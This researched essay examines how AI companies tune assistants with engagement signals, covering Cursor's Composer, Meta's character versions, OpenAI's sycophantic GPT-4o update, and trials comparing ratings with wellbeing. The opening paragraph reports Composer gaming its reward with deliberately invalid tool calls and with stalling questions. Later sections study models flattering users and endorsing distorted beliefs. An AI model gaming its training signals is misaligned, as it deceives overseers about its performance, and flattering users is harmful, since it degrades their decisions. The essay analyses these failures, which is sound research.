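Composer also learned two ways to avoid penalties. It calls tools to read files or run commands, and Cursor at first discarded training examples with an invalid tool call, so these calls carried no penalty. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting them as negative examples. Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because part of the reward depended on its edits and it could not lose points for code it had not written. Cursor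 noticed in its monitoring that the share of responses with edits was falling, and changed the reward.

At Meta, training on heart reactions roughly halved the number of follow-up questions, while at Cursor a reward based on edits produced too many. Clarifying questions help users with some requests but not others, and neither reward accounted for that.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes cheating more likely but also harder to get away with. They reason that a model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, while real users need working code and complain when they don't get it, so each trick becomes a bug report. This is a reasonable point about programming, where Composer gets its feedback within about an hour and bad code often fails visibly. It applies less well to other kinds of advice. Someone who follows a bad suggestion about a pension may not find out for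 ten years, so their complaint would not appear in that day's feedback. Even in programming, engineers had to watch the statistics to stop the second trick.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* describes a router that sends each request either to a fast model or to a slower one that reasons at length. OpenAI continuously trained the router on live signals, including measured correctness, when users switched models and which responses they preferred. The company later removed the router for free users and those on the $5 plan, who now get a fast model by default, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*.

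### Fifteen versions of Meta's characters

Meta's AI characters are the most fully documented public example of both routes working together. Nie and colleagues can measure users' engagement with a finished model, but not which changes to its weights would increase that engagement, so they use reward models to estimate this.

Each cycle starts with conversations from the current version. Meta filters them for privacy and safety, picks a varied sample and has annotators rank alternative responses by how engaging they are. It trains the main reward model on these rankings. Next, Meta generates several responses to real users' messages, keeps the highest-scoring ones and trains the next version to imitate them. Predictions of whether users will continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up also help rank these responses. Meta then uses reinforcement learning, with scores from the same reward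 model. It left the predictions out of this step because they had biases, such as thumbs-up clustering around farewells, that would have made them too easy to exploit.

Meta built 15 versions this way, seven before the public launch in July 2024 and eight between August 2024 and April 2025. Meta ran its usual one-week test of each of the later eight against the version then in use. The table gives the results and the reward model's win rate, which is the share of prompts on which it scored the new version's response higher than the old one's. Meta computed the win rate separately for prompts from users and prompts from internal testers.

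| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, user prompts | Win rate, internal prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.1% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

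Nie and colleagues count seven of the eight as improving both breadth and depth, but their detailed figures show that version 8 lost a little breadth, which leaves six. Both gains were statistically significant only for versions 10, 11, 13 and 14. Single updates still produced impressive gains of up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

Version 12 was the failure in the series, with depth falling by 2.9% and breadth unchanged. On user prompts, the reward model had scored its responses higher than its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, the highest win rate of any version. Training had pushed the model toward responses that the reward model scored too highly and that people did not find more engaging. The win rate on internal prompts had dropped to 43.7%, which was a warning sign.

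Meta then decided to keep win rates below 65%, and ideally around 60%. Nie and colleagues write that versions 13 to 15 stayed within this limit, but their table lists 68.1% for version 14, which had the largest gain in breadth of any version. Version 11 had also exceeded 65% and done very well. The gap between the two win rates distinguishes the failure from the successes better. It was 27 points for version 12, which failed, and 11 for version 14. But the series had only one failure, so there is little evidence for either rule.

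The live tests shaped Meta's training methods as well as its launches. In one test, Meta trained the same model with reinforcement learning on either recent users' prompts or prompts from earlier versions. Training on the recent prompts produced 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth than the earlier prompts did. In another test, a change of training algorithm raised breadth by 1.5%, and Meta adopted it. A winning method carries over into later candidates, so one test can influence many versions.

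Some of the gains came from new features. Letting users ask for images raised breadth by 1.7% in version 9, and version 10 began to send pictures unprompted. Users would probably welcome some of the other changes. Between versions 2 and 8, the share of responses that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%. Over the same versions, the share with a positive tone rose from 47% to 63%, which could mean more warmth or more flattery.

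Nie and colleagues report no later outcomes for users of any version, so their results do not show whether the people who got version 14 became less lonely, slept worse or saw more of their friends than those in the control arm.

### What selection does on its own

A company that never trains on user signals can still end up optimizing its assistant for engagement through its choice of which updates to launch. An update intended to fix one behavior usually changes others too, since even a new line in the system prompt affects every response. If the company launches an update only when return rates hold up, it keeps side effects that bring users back and rejects those that put them off, even if they were accidental. This preserves real improvements, but it might also preserve habits such as agreeing with users' mistakes, hiding uncertainty so that they don't try a competitor, or adding a new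 question to a complete answer.

This may not matter much, mainly because each test provides so little information. A yes-or-no launch decision supplies at most one bit, and picking the best of five candidates supplies about 2.3. The Copilot team described earlier ran live tests of 24 candidates over two phases, so its launch decisions could hardly have specified a detailed new personality. So far, this kind of selection has probably influenced assistants much less than training has. But a single bit can matter a great deal if the candidates are very different, and companies are running more tests.

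A simple model shows when selection would hurt users. Suppose a candidate changes engagement by

E = H + F,

where H is the part that comes from being more helpful and F the part that comes from being more flattering. Its benefit to users is

B = H − cF,

where c is the harm done per unit of engagement gained by flattery. Let H and F vary independently across candidates, following normal distributions with mean zero and variances var H and var F. The company sees only E. For a candidate with a given E, the expected share due to help is var H ÷ (var H + var F), and the rest is due to flattery. The expected benefit per unit of engagement is therefore

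(var H − c var F) ÷ (var H + var F).

If help has a variance of 1, flattery has a variance of 3, and c = 0.5, the standard deviation of E is √4 = 2. The best of five draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.163 standard deviations above the mean, so launching the most engaging of five candidates raises engagement by an average of 2.33. Help accounts for a quarter of this (0.58) and flattery for the rest (1.74). Benefit therefore changes by 0.58 − 0.5 × 1.74 = −0.29, which leaves users worse off even though the company sees a clear success.

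These numbers are illustrative, and some other values give the opposite result. Benefit rises whenever c is smaller than var H ÷ var F.

| var H | var F | c | Engagement, best of five | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.5 | +2.33 | −0.29 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.2 | +2.33 | +0.23 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | +1.64 | +0.41 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | +2.33 | +1.45 |

Testing more candidates makes the effect larger but never reverses it. With the values in the first row, choosing the most engaging of twenty candidates raises engagement by 3.73 and lowers benefit by 0.47. Selecting for engagement will mostly select for helpfulness if one candidate is much more capable than the others, but mostly for charm if they are about equally capable and differ mainly in personality.

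Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a more general result that doesn't need normal distributions. If a system draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest score, the average level of any trait g changes by

N × Cov(g, U^(N−1)),

where U is the response's rank among all possible responses, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. The covariance is positive if the trait tends to accompany high values of U^(N−1). When N is large, this quantity is close to zero except near the top of the ranking, so a trait can spread because it is common among the very best scorers, even if it doesn't raise the typical score. The theorem concerns responses, but the same mathematics applies to a company choosing among N randomly varying model versions. If every candidate flatters equally, the covariance is zero and selection adds no flattery.

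Flattery does seem to have the kind of appeal assumed in the model. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more than people did, and that sycophancy increased users' trust in the models. The value of c is harder to find because it depends on what happens to people who act on flattering advice.

A company can still reduce the risk without knowing c. For training, Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that keeps sycophancy from rising above its level in the original model. A company could also measure candidates' sycophancy offline and reject those that score badly before any user sees them. In the simple model, rejecting them shrinks var F, so a larger share of the winner's engagement gain comes from help.

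## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update had done well in its A/B test, but OpenAI began withdrawing it on April 28 because it flattered users. This is the best-documented case of a company soon regretting a version that had done well in a live test.

OpenAI published two posts about the episode within a week of the full release. A newspaper investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries followed seven months later. It draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Some spoke with the company's approval and others spoke anonymously.

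### OpenAI's account

The update combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI says each had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how harmless changes can combine this way. Suppose a flattering answer loses 1 point on the main signal, and two new changes each give it 0.6 points. With either change alone, the answer still loses 0.4 points, but with both it gains 0.2, so training starts to encourage flattery. Testing the changes one at a time would not reveal this.

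The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, but no evaluation in the launch process measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but according to OpenAI they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

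OpenAI then had to weigh good test results against its testers' unease. It decided to launch the update, and later called this "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and was complete the next day. Late on Sunday the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

### The employees' account

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers had made many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different recipes. OpenAI picked the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety, then tested those on users. One version, which staff came to call HH, stood out. Four employees said that users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. Neither account gives the size of HH's lead, the number of users or the length of the test.

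The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, also tried HH. One member said the team thought HH seemed off because it did too much to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

The employees' account is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. They could both be true if the discussion took place outside the formal review. But if the employees are right, the people who decided to launch may have had a much more specific warning than a vague feeling.

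The most vocal users complained immediately after the launch. One asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Teams at OpenAI examined how they had made HH and concluded that they had given too much weight in training to exchanges that users liked. The company went back to GG, a version from late March.

### Which part failed

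The problem began with the training signal. Companies test candidate models because training sometimes goes wrong, so the A/B test's failure to stop this update also needs explaining.

As far as anyone has reported, the A/B test accurately measured what OpenAI meant it to measure. Users preferred HH and returned more often, so a larger sample would only have made the company more confident. But the test was a poor check on this particular change, because the model had been trained to earn more thumbs-up ratings and the test counted those too. That gave the model an advantage whether or not its answers had improved, as with Meta's hearts.

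The A/B test could have detected the flattery if OpenAI had scored the answers for it. If, for example, 5% of the old version's answers and 10% of the new version's were sycophantic, a reliable grader scoring about 430 randomly chosen answers from each version would have had an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 0.05 threshold. OpenAI measured sycophancy in live tests a few months later, when it compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o.

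OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of its two posts, attributes the flattery to a focus on short-term feedback and says the company did not fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time. A longer test might have helped if users came to like HH less over time. But many users disliked HH within a day or two, so the length of the test is a weak explanation for why OpenAI missed its flattery. The people most absorbed by a flattering assistant may also return every day for months, and they count as successes in a return rate however long the test runs.

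Averaging over users doesn't explain much about HH either, because its flattery was obvious to a great many people. Averaging matters more for rare and serious harm. After GPT-5 came out, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a test arm of a million users would include 700 such people. If a new version doubled that number, averages would hardly change, but the count of people affected would be 1,400 against 700, a gap of about fifteen standard errors. With 10,000 people per arm, the expected counts would be 14 and 7, a difference that chance could easily produce. A company therefore needs both a measure of the rare harm and a large test. In the spring of 2025 OpenAI had no such measure, because it was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

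The programmer Simon Willison thought OpenAI's biggest miss was letting its automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks by its expert testers. The launch decision was the last chance to stop HH, and some staff had noticed the problem by then. A company would ship very little if it dropped an update whenever a few testers felt uneasy, but it can delay the update for a week to find out what is bothering them, much as the Copilot team held back candidates in which its staff found faults.

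The decision to overrule the testers led most directly to the launch, but the missing metric was the more fundamental failure. Better use of expert judgment would probably have stopped HH, but experts can miss problems, and neither account mentions a similar objection to GG.

### Complaints and the March version

A more favorable reading of the episode is that the system worked, because users found within days what the evaluations had missed, and OpenAI acted on the first weekend. OpenAI makes a version of this argument when it says that real-world use helps it spot subtle changes in tone and style. If a bad update lasts only four or five days, perhaps a test that misses it does little harm.

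This reading fits HH, but not GG, the version that replaced it. On the Sunday after the launch, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" GPT-4o updates had made its personality too sycophantic, 9to5Mac reported. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, these updates included GG. OpenAI still went back to GG because an older version would have lost recent gains in mathematics, science and coding. It also adjusted the system prompt of the model that stayed in use, but has since acknowledged that a prompt affects a model's output less than further training does.

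GPT-4o remained the default until GPT-5 replaced it in August. OpenAI then published a comparison of the two in the GPT-5 system card. On a fixed set of messages, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 (lower means less sycophantic). In early A/B tests, a random sample of answers showed 69% less sycophancy from GPT-5 among free users and 75% less among paid users, so GPT-4o was still giving sycophantic answers three to four times as often. The card does not include the underlying rates, so these answers could have been common or fairly rare. The GPT-4o of August may also have differed from GG.

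The newspaper found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Reporters collected these cases without a comparison group, so it's unknown how many would have occurred with a less sycophantic model. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that GPT-4o had in rare instances failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency.

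Complaints are a poor safeguard against this kind of harm because the people affected may be delighted with the product. One of the first warnings, in hindsight, was a run of emails that Altman and other leaders received in March 2025, before the launch of HH, from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

When OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August, users complained and asked for it back. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) describes the resulting campaign, #keep4o, in which people called GPT-4o a companion or a substitute for a therapist and its successors "cold" and "soulless". Others objected that GPT-5's output was worse. Within a week, OpenAI had made GPT-4o available again to all paid users, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. Complaints, which had earlier led OpenAI to withdraw a sycophantic version within days, helped keep GPT-4o available for another six months, until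 OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026.

### What forum posts showed earlier

Attached users who don't complain may still talk about their attachment. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) examined 137,154 posts by 89,346 people on a ChatGPT forum on Reddit, the largest public record of such talk they could use. The posts date from December 2022 to November 2025. Software grouped them into recurring topics without a preset list, and a language model then labeled each post.

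Posts about using ChatGPT for emotional support or therapy rose from 0.7% of the total in January 2023 to 3.0% in November 2025. Posts about attachment or companionship rose from 0.6% to a peak of 3.8% in April 2025. The researchers fitted a line to each trend and let it bend only on the dates of twelve major model releases. Both lines turned upward at the release of GPT-4o in May 2024.

The study also examines how soon someone watching the forum could have known. Its monitoring method, PuLSE (Public and Longitudinal Signals for Evaluation), raises an alert when there is strong evidence that a topic's average strength in new posts is more than 5% above its past level. Daily checks would normally produce many false alarms, so PuLSE uses a statistical test that limits the total chance of a false alarm, set to 10% in this study, however long the monitoring continues. Applied to the old posts,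 PuLSE would have raised an alert about therapy on October 29, 2024, almost six months before HH.

By then OpenAI knew of the risk in principle. The GPT-4o system card of August 2024 had a section on emotional reliance, and Altman said a year later that the company had been tracking the issue "for the past year or so". Dai and colleagues add evidence, from a source open to anyone, that the behavior was growing months before OpenAI publicly acknowledged its effect on users.

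The early date is also partly due to hindsight. The researchers already knew to watch for therapy, and the first set of topics, learned from posts up to March 2023, would never have triggered an alert. Forum users tend to be younger and more often male than the public, and they post only what they think is worth posting. A rise in posts about therapy also does not mean a rise in harm. About 20% of these posts described a positive effect on the writer's life, compared with 1.8% of all posts.

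Still, the forum complaints showed that emotional engagement mattered to users more than a count of messages would suggest. In the week after GPT-5's release, at least 30.5% of the complaints about it involved emotional engagement, while OpenAI's researchers put companionship and social-emotional issues at only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages.

The forum posts span years, but they can't establish that GPT-4o caused the trend, because ChatGPT's memory feature arrived at about the same time. An A/B test of HH against GG can attribute a difference to the version, but it wouldn't detect any attachment that both versions increased equally. A company could use the forum to decide what to measure in a randomized test.

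### OpenAI's reforms

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B test results are good. It also promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process, to let volunteers try some models in an "alpha" phase before release, and to announce even subtle updates. In its first post, OpenAI also promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

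The sycophancy evaluations are the best documented of these. For GPT-5, OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. This probably reduced sycophancy, but it also makes a similar offline score a less convincing check, just as thumbs ratings were a poor check on HH because it had been trained on them. The measurement on live traffic is better evidence, though it would be weaker if its grader had the same blind spots as the one used in training.

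Later work has concentrated on mental health. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that an update made with help from more than 170 mental health experts had reduced undesirable responses in sensitive conversations by 65–80%. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) includes tests in which simulated users with mental health problems pressure the model. The card's safety chapter has no section on sycophancy, although OpenAI may test for it without publishing the results.

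OpenAI now announces small changes. Its *Model Release Notes* record an edit to the personality instructions of GPT-5.2 Instant in January 2026, and *GPT-5.6* (2026) is a system card for an August update to ChatGPT's models. On long-term satisfaction, OpenAI said in August 2025 that it had changed how it uses feedback, but it did not describe the change.

Outsiders know much less about the alpha phase and the power to block launches, because they see only the versions that ship. An alpha phase would probably have caught HH, since volunteers are likely to resemble the vocal users who hated it. It would be less likely to catch a version like GG, whose most affected users were grateful.

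*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) cites legal filings that call the testing described in GPT-5's system card inadequate for the behaviors that could lead to tragedies. According to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026), a group of 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI on June 12, 2026, for records on subjects including sycophancy and user retention. Those records could show whether a sycophancy evaluation has ever stopped the release of a version that users liked.

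## Whether ratings and use track what happens to people

There is a good case for judging versions by how much people use them, provided that people choose deliberately and can tell whether an answer helped them. People know their own aims better than a company does, and they can switch to a rival if an assistant wastes their time. If they return more often to one version than to another, the simplest explanation is that it helps them more. Economists use the term "revealed preference" for this way of inferring what people want from what they choose. Judging versions by use also means the company doesn't have to decide what is good for its customers.

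### When more use means more benefit

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, drop the first assumption. They model a company that runs a feed of posts or videos and wants to make its users happy, but can observe only their behavior. They compare it to a party host whose guests have nearly emptied a bowl of chips. The guests may want more, or they may hope the host will move the bowl elsewhere.

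Each user in the model has an impulsive side and a considered side, and the considered side defines the user's real interests. It gets an average value v from each item while its interest lasts, and after each item its interest continues with probability q. Each item also costs W, the value of spending the time elsewhere. The impulsive side goes straight on to the next item with probability p, even if the considered side has had enough. The expected number of items in a session is

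T = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p),

and the expected net benefit to the user is

S = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − pW ÷ (1 − p).

In both formulas, the first term covers the time when the user benefits from the feed, and the second covers the time when they would rather have stopped. The considered side also decides whether to open the feed. If S would be negative, the user doesn't open it, and T and S are both zero.

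The company can measure T but not S. Here are some invented values, with W = 1:

| | v | q | p | Items per session | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1.5 | 4/5 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Interest lasts longer | 1.5 | 6/7 | 0 | 7 | 3.5 |
| Harder to stop | 1.5 | 4/5 | 2/3 | 7 | 0.5 |
| Harder still to stop | 1.5 | 4/5 | 3/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Better items, finished sooner | 3 | 1/2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

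The second and third rows look identical in a test scored on session length, but users gain in one and lose most of their benefit in the other. In the fourth row, users have quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a company changes only p, the value that produces the longest sessions leaves users with no net benefit. Users quit at a slightly higher value, so as the company raises p, use climbs steadily and then collapses.

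Some changes make a product both better and harder to stop using. If v in the example equals 1.5 + 0.8p, benefit rises from 2.5 to 3.5 as p goes from 0 to 1/2. It then falls, reaching zero when p is about 0.86, while sessions keep getting longer. So even if increased use accompanied greater benefit in one update, it may not in the next.

The last row of the table matters most for assistants. A version that settles a question in two messages instead of five helps people more, even though they use it less. This can happen even when people aren't using the assistant on impulse.

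In this model, return visits track benefit better than session length does, because the user's considered side decides whether to come back. But the user in the third row returns as reliably as the user in the first while getting a fifth of the benefit. The model also assumes that people estimate their benefit correctly, but someone whose assistant tells them a quarrel was entirely their sister's fault may never learn what an apology would have achieved.

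### Trials in which use rose

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 981 adults in a four-week trial of ChatGPT by MIT and OpenAI. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to one of three kinds of conversation. They recorded how long people used ChatGPT and gave them questionnaires on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use of it.

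*Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, from OpenAI and MIT Media Lab, reports that people with the engaging voice spent an average of 6.2 minutes a day with ChatGPT, compared with 4.4 for people using text. Although it increased use, the engaging voice did not lead to worse outcomes than the other two versions.

It is less clear whether voice did people any good. People in both voice arms ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent than those using text, but this comparison adjusts for minutes of use. Voice changed how long people used the assistant, so people with equal minutes in different arms may not be alike. Meta's depth metric has the same problem when it compares only active users.

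The trial's better-known result is that people who used ChatGPT for longer each day finished the month lonelier, saw less of other people, and were more dependent and more compulsive in their use, even after adjustment for their earlier scores. This link is correlational because the researchers did not assign anyone to heavy use. A person whose relationship ends in the second week may become lonelier and talk to ChatGPT more for the same reason. The study also had no group without a chatbot, and it provides little evidence about very heavy use, since participants had to talk for at least five minutes a day and averaged 5.3.

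In a companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) analyzed more than 3 million conversations. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations, so an average over all users could hide harm to this small group.

In a smaller trial, a more elaborate chatbot kept people coming back but had no clear effect on what they ate. Li, Balloccu and colleagues (2025, *When LLMs Can't Help*) followed 81 people who logged their meals for seven weeks. One group got feedback on their food diaries from a chatbot that used fixed templates. A second group got messages reworded by a language model, and a third also got counselling from a model trained on examples of dietary support.

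The template group used the chatbot on 5.3 days in the first week and 4.4 in the last. The counselling group went from 4.9 days to 5.1, a significantly better trend (p = 0.02). But neither group with a language model did significantly better than the template group on calories, any of the five nutrients or mood. The only significant dietary difference was in carbohydrates, between the counselling group and the rewording group. With 18 dietary comparisons at the 0.05 threshold, chance would produce about one such result.

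This is weak evidence that the counselling did nothing. The group that received it moved 3.3 percentage points closer to its calorie goals, compared with 0.6 for the template group. With fewer than 30 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit of that size. The models were also small. The rise in days of use is hard to interpret because the chatbot's offer of counselling every Friday gave that group an extra reason to open it.

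In a separate evaluation, 20 people preferred the reworded messages about 65% of the time. But in the trial, the group that received them did not use the chatbot significantly more than the template group, nor did it eat significantly closer to its dietary goals.

### Warmer and more agreeable versions

Experiments on sycophancy provide the clearest evidence that ratings can rise while people's judgment gets worse. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, published in Science in March 2026, includes three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute in which forum users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their behavior. In the third, 800 people talked with a chatbot about a real conflict from their past, and the chatbot either endorsed or criticized what they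 had done.

Participants rated the endorsing replies 9–15% higher in quality and were about 13% more inclined to return for similar questions. Their willingness to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship was 28% and 21% lower in the imagined disputes and 10% lower in the real ones. When they wrote to the other person, 50% apologized or admitted fault after an endorsing reply, compared with 75% after a critical one. A company that compared the two chatbots by ratings and intended returns would have chosen the endorsing one, which would have left more disputes unresolved if people acted as they said they would.

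The researchers measured intentions and letters straight after the conversation, not what happened between the two people later. Some participants in the live chats may have been right, in which case an apology might not have helped them. The experiments also compare approval with disapproval, so part of the gap could come from criticism making people more conciliatory rather than flattery making them less so.

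Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. They randomly assigned each person to a sycophantic or challenging version of GPT-4o, a neutral version for comparison, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters chosen because simple agreement might be unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

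People found the sycophantic version more helpful than the neutral one, felt better after talking to it and were more inclined to act on its advice. Over the three weeks, they were less satisfied with their contact with other people (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The difference was small, and the researchers had preregistered the measure as exploratory. The two groups spent the same amount of time with others, and their emotional well-being did not differ.

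In a further experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that a single sycophantic conversation did not make people blame the other person more, or see the other side less, than a neutral one did. This is some reason to think the comparison with a critical chatbot enlarged the effects in the Science paper, although the questions in the two studies differed.

They also let 500 people try all three styles without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. People who chose it were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. A side-by-side choice records only which style won, so it would not show this difference.

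Friendliness seems to work differently from agreement. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how much a model acted like a friend, for instance by joking, claiming feelings and taking an interest in the user. They added a fixed pattern, at one of five strengths, to the numbers the model computes as it processes text. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked to one of these versions every weekday.

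On scales from 0 to 100, people rated the friendlier versions 7.4 points more engaging and 5.4 points more likeable than the colder ones. But after a month, the estimated difference in emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05, which rules out all but very small effects in either direction. For loneliness and social connection, the estimated difference was 0.04, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.10, so a slight benefit is possible.

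A short test would have overstated how much more engaging people found the friendlier versions, whose lead fell from 11 points in the first conversation to 4 in the twentieth. But people with the friendlier versions also felt sadder when conversations ended, and this difference grew over the month. They also became more interested in having an AI companion in future. If such attachment brings people back, a return rate could stay high after the enjoyment has faded, but the trial could not test this because it required people to talk every weekday.

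Asking about helpfulness instead of enjoyment would have given a better answer here, since people did not find the friendlier versions more helpful. But it would not have worked in the sycophancy trial, where people did find the agreeable version more helpful. People apparently notice that small talk isn't useful more easily than they notice the same about agreement.

### After people act on the advice

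Following advice is a much stronger sign of confidence in it than a thumbs-up. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial run for the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, in which 2,302 people talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice. Even when the advice was high-stakes, more than 60% said they had followed it.

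Their well-being was slightly lower than the control group's straight after the conversation, and by the follow-up the difference had disappeared (−0.02 on the researchers' combined scale, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.04). People who followed the advice felt better than those who didn't, but so did people who followed suggestions about their hobbies. Perhaps acting on any suggestion improves mood, or perhaps people who are ready to change something both follow advice and feel better.

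The early dip is a reason for caution about scoring conversations by how people feel at the end. Talking about a debt or a failing marriage can be unpleasant and still worthwhile. Other experiments have found an early lift that may not last. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that chatting with an AI raised people's momentary well-being more than writing in a journal did. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), loneliness fell after each daily session with a chatbot, but over the week it also fell in the control group.

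Well-being after three weeks is also a narrow test of advice. Someone who follows good advice about changing careers may be busier and more anxious a month later. The trial did not measure whether people found better jobs or recovered from an illness, so it does not show that the advice was useless.

In one part of the trial, people both trusted one version more and benefited slightly more from it. The researchers gave GPT-4o personal details about a randomly chosen half of the people seeking advice. Of these people, 77.7% followed the advice, compared with 73.6% of the others, and their well-being at the follow-up was higher by 0.05 on the combined scale. They still did no better than people who had chatted about hobbies, so Luettgau and colleagues think personalization probably offset a negative effect of discussing problems.

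*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a six-week randomized trial of Flourish, an app built to improve students' well-being through short chatbot conversations and exercises based on well-being research. Students given the app reported more positive emotions than the control group, so a chatbot product can benefit its users. But the trial compared having the app with not having it, so it cannot show whether a version that students used more would help them more.

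*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines logs of real conversations with Claude for signs that the assistant might distort users' beliefs, make judgments for them or script their personal decisions. Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with these signs than to others. In about 50 cases, people sent a partner, relative or former partner a message that Claude had drafted or coached them to write, and many then regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". In about 50 other cases, people came to believe conspiracy theories or other distorted accounts that Claude had endorsed, and most expressed no regret.

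A company that let users revise their ratings later might learn about the regretted messages, but it would probably hear nothing from most of the people with false beliefs. The study can't show how common either outcome is. Each conversation was analyzed separately, so the results leave out anyone who regretted the advice later and didn't tell Claude in the same conversation.

### Noisy, unrelated or opposed

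Critics of engagement metrics make three claims, and each calls for a different remedy. To see how the claims differ, suppose a company ran a hundred A/B tests and also measured how people in every arm were doing months later. It could then plot how much each version raised the engagement metric against how much it benefited people.

If the scores are only noisy measures of benefit, a plot of benefit against score slopes upward with a lot of scatter, and choosing the higher-scoring version helps people on average. If the scores are unrelated to benefit, there is no slope, and choosing the higher-scoring version does users no more good than choosing at random. If higher scores go with less benefit, the plot slopes downward, and choosing the higher-scoring version tends to harm users. Larger tests make each score more precise but don't change the slope.

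Each of these studies compares at most a few versions, so none can supply the whole plot. They suggest that the slope depends on what people use the assistant for and on how the versions differ.

For advice about personal conflicts, the evidence suggests that ratings and use move in the opposite direction from users' outcomes when the versions differ mainly in how much they agree with the user. Both sycophancy studies support this, one with results on intentions to make amends and the other with results on satisfaction with other people. They suggest that c, the harm from flattery in the earlier model of selection, is above zero, but they don't provide a value for it. They also don't show that every popular change to personal advice is harmful, since giving the assistant relevant details about the user raised both trust and well-being.

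For company and emotional support, Kirk and colleagues give good evidence that liking a friendlier version is unrelated to emotional health after a month. The evidence on heavy use is too weak to show that it is harmful. For diet, the seven-week trial is consistent with a small benefit or none.

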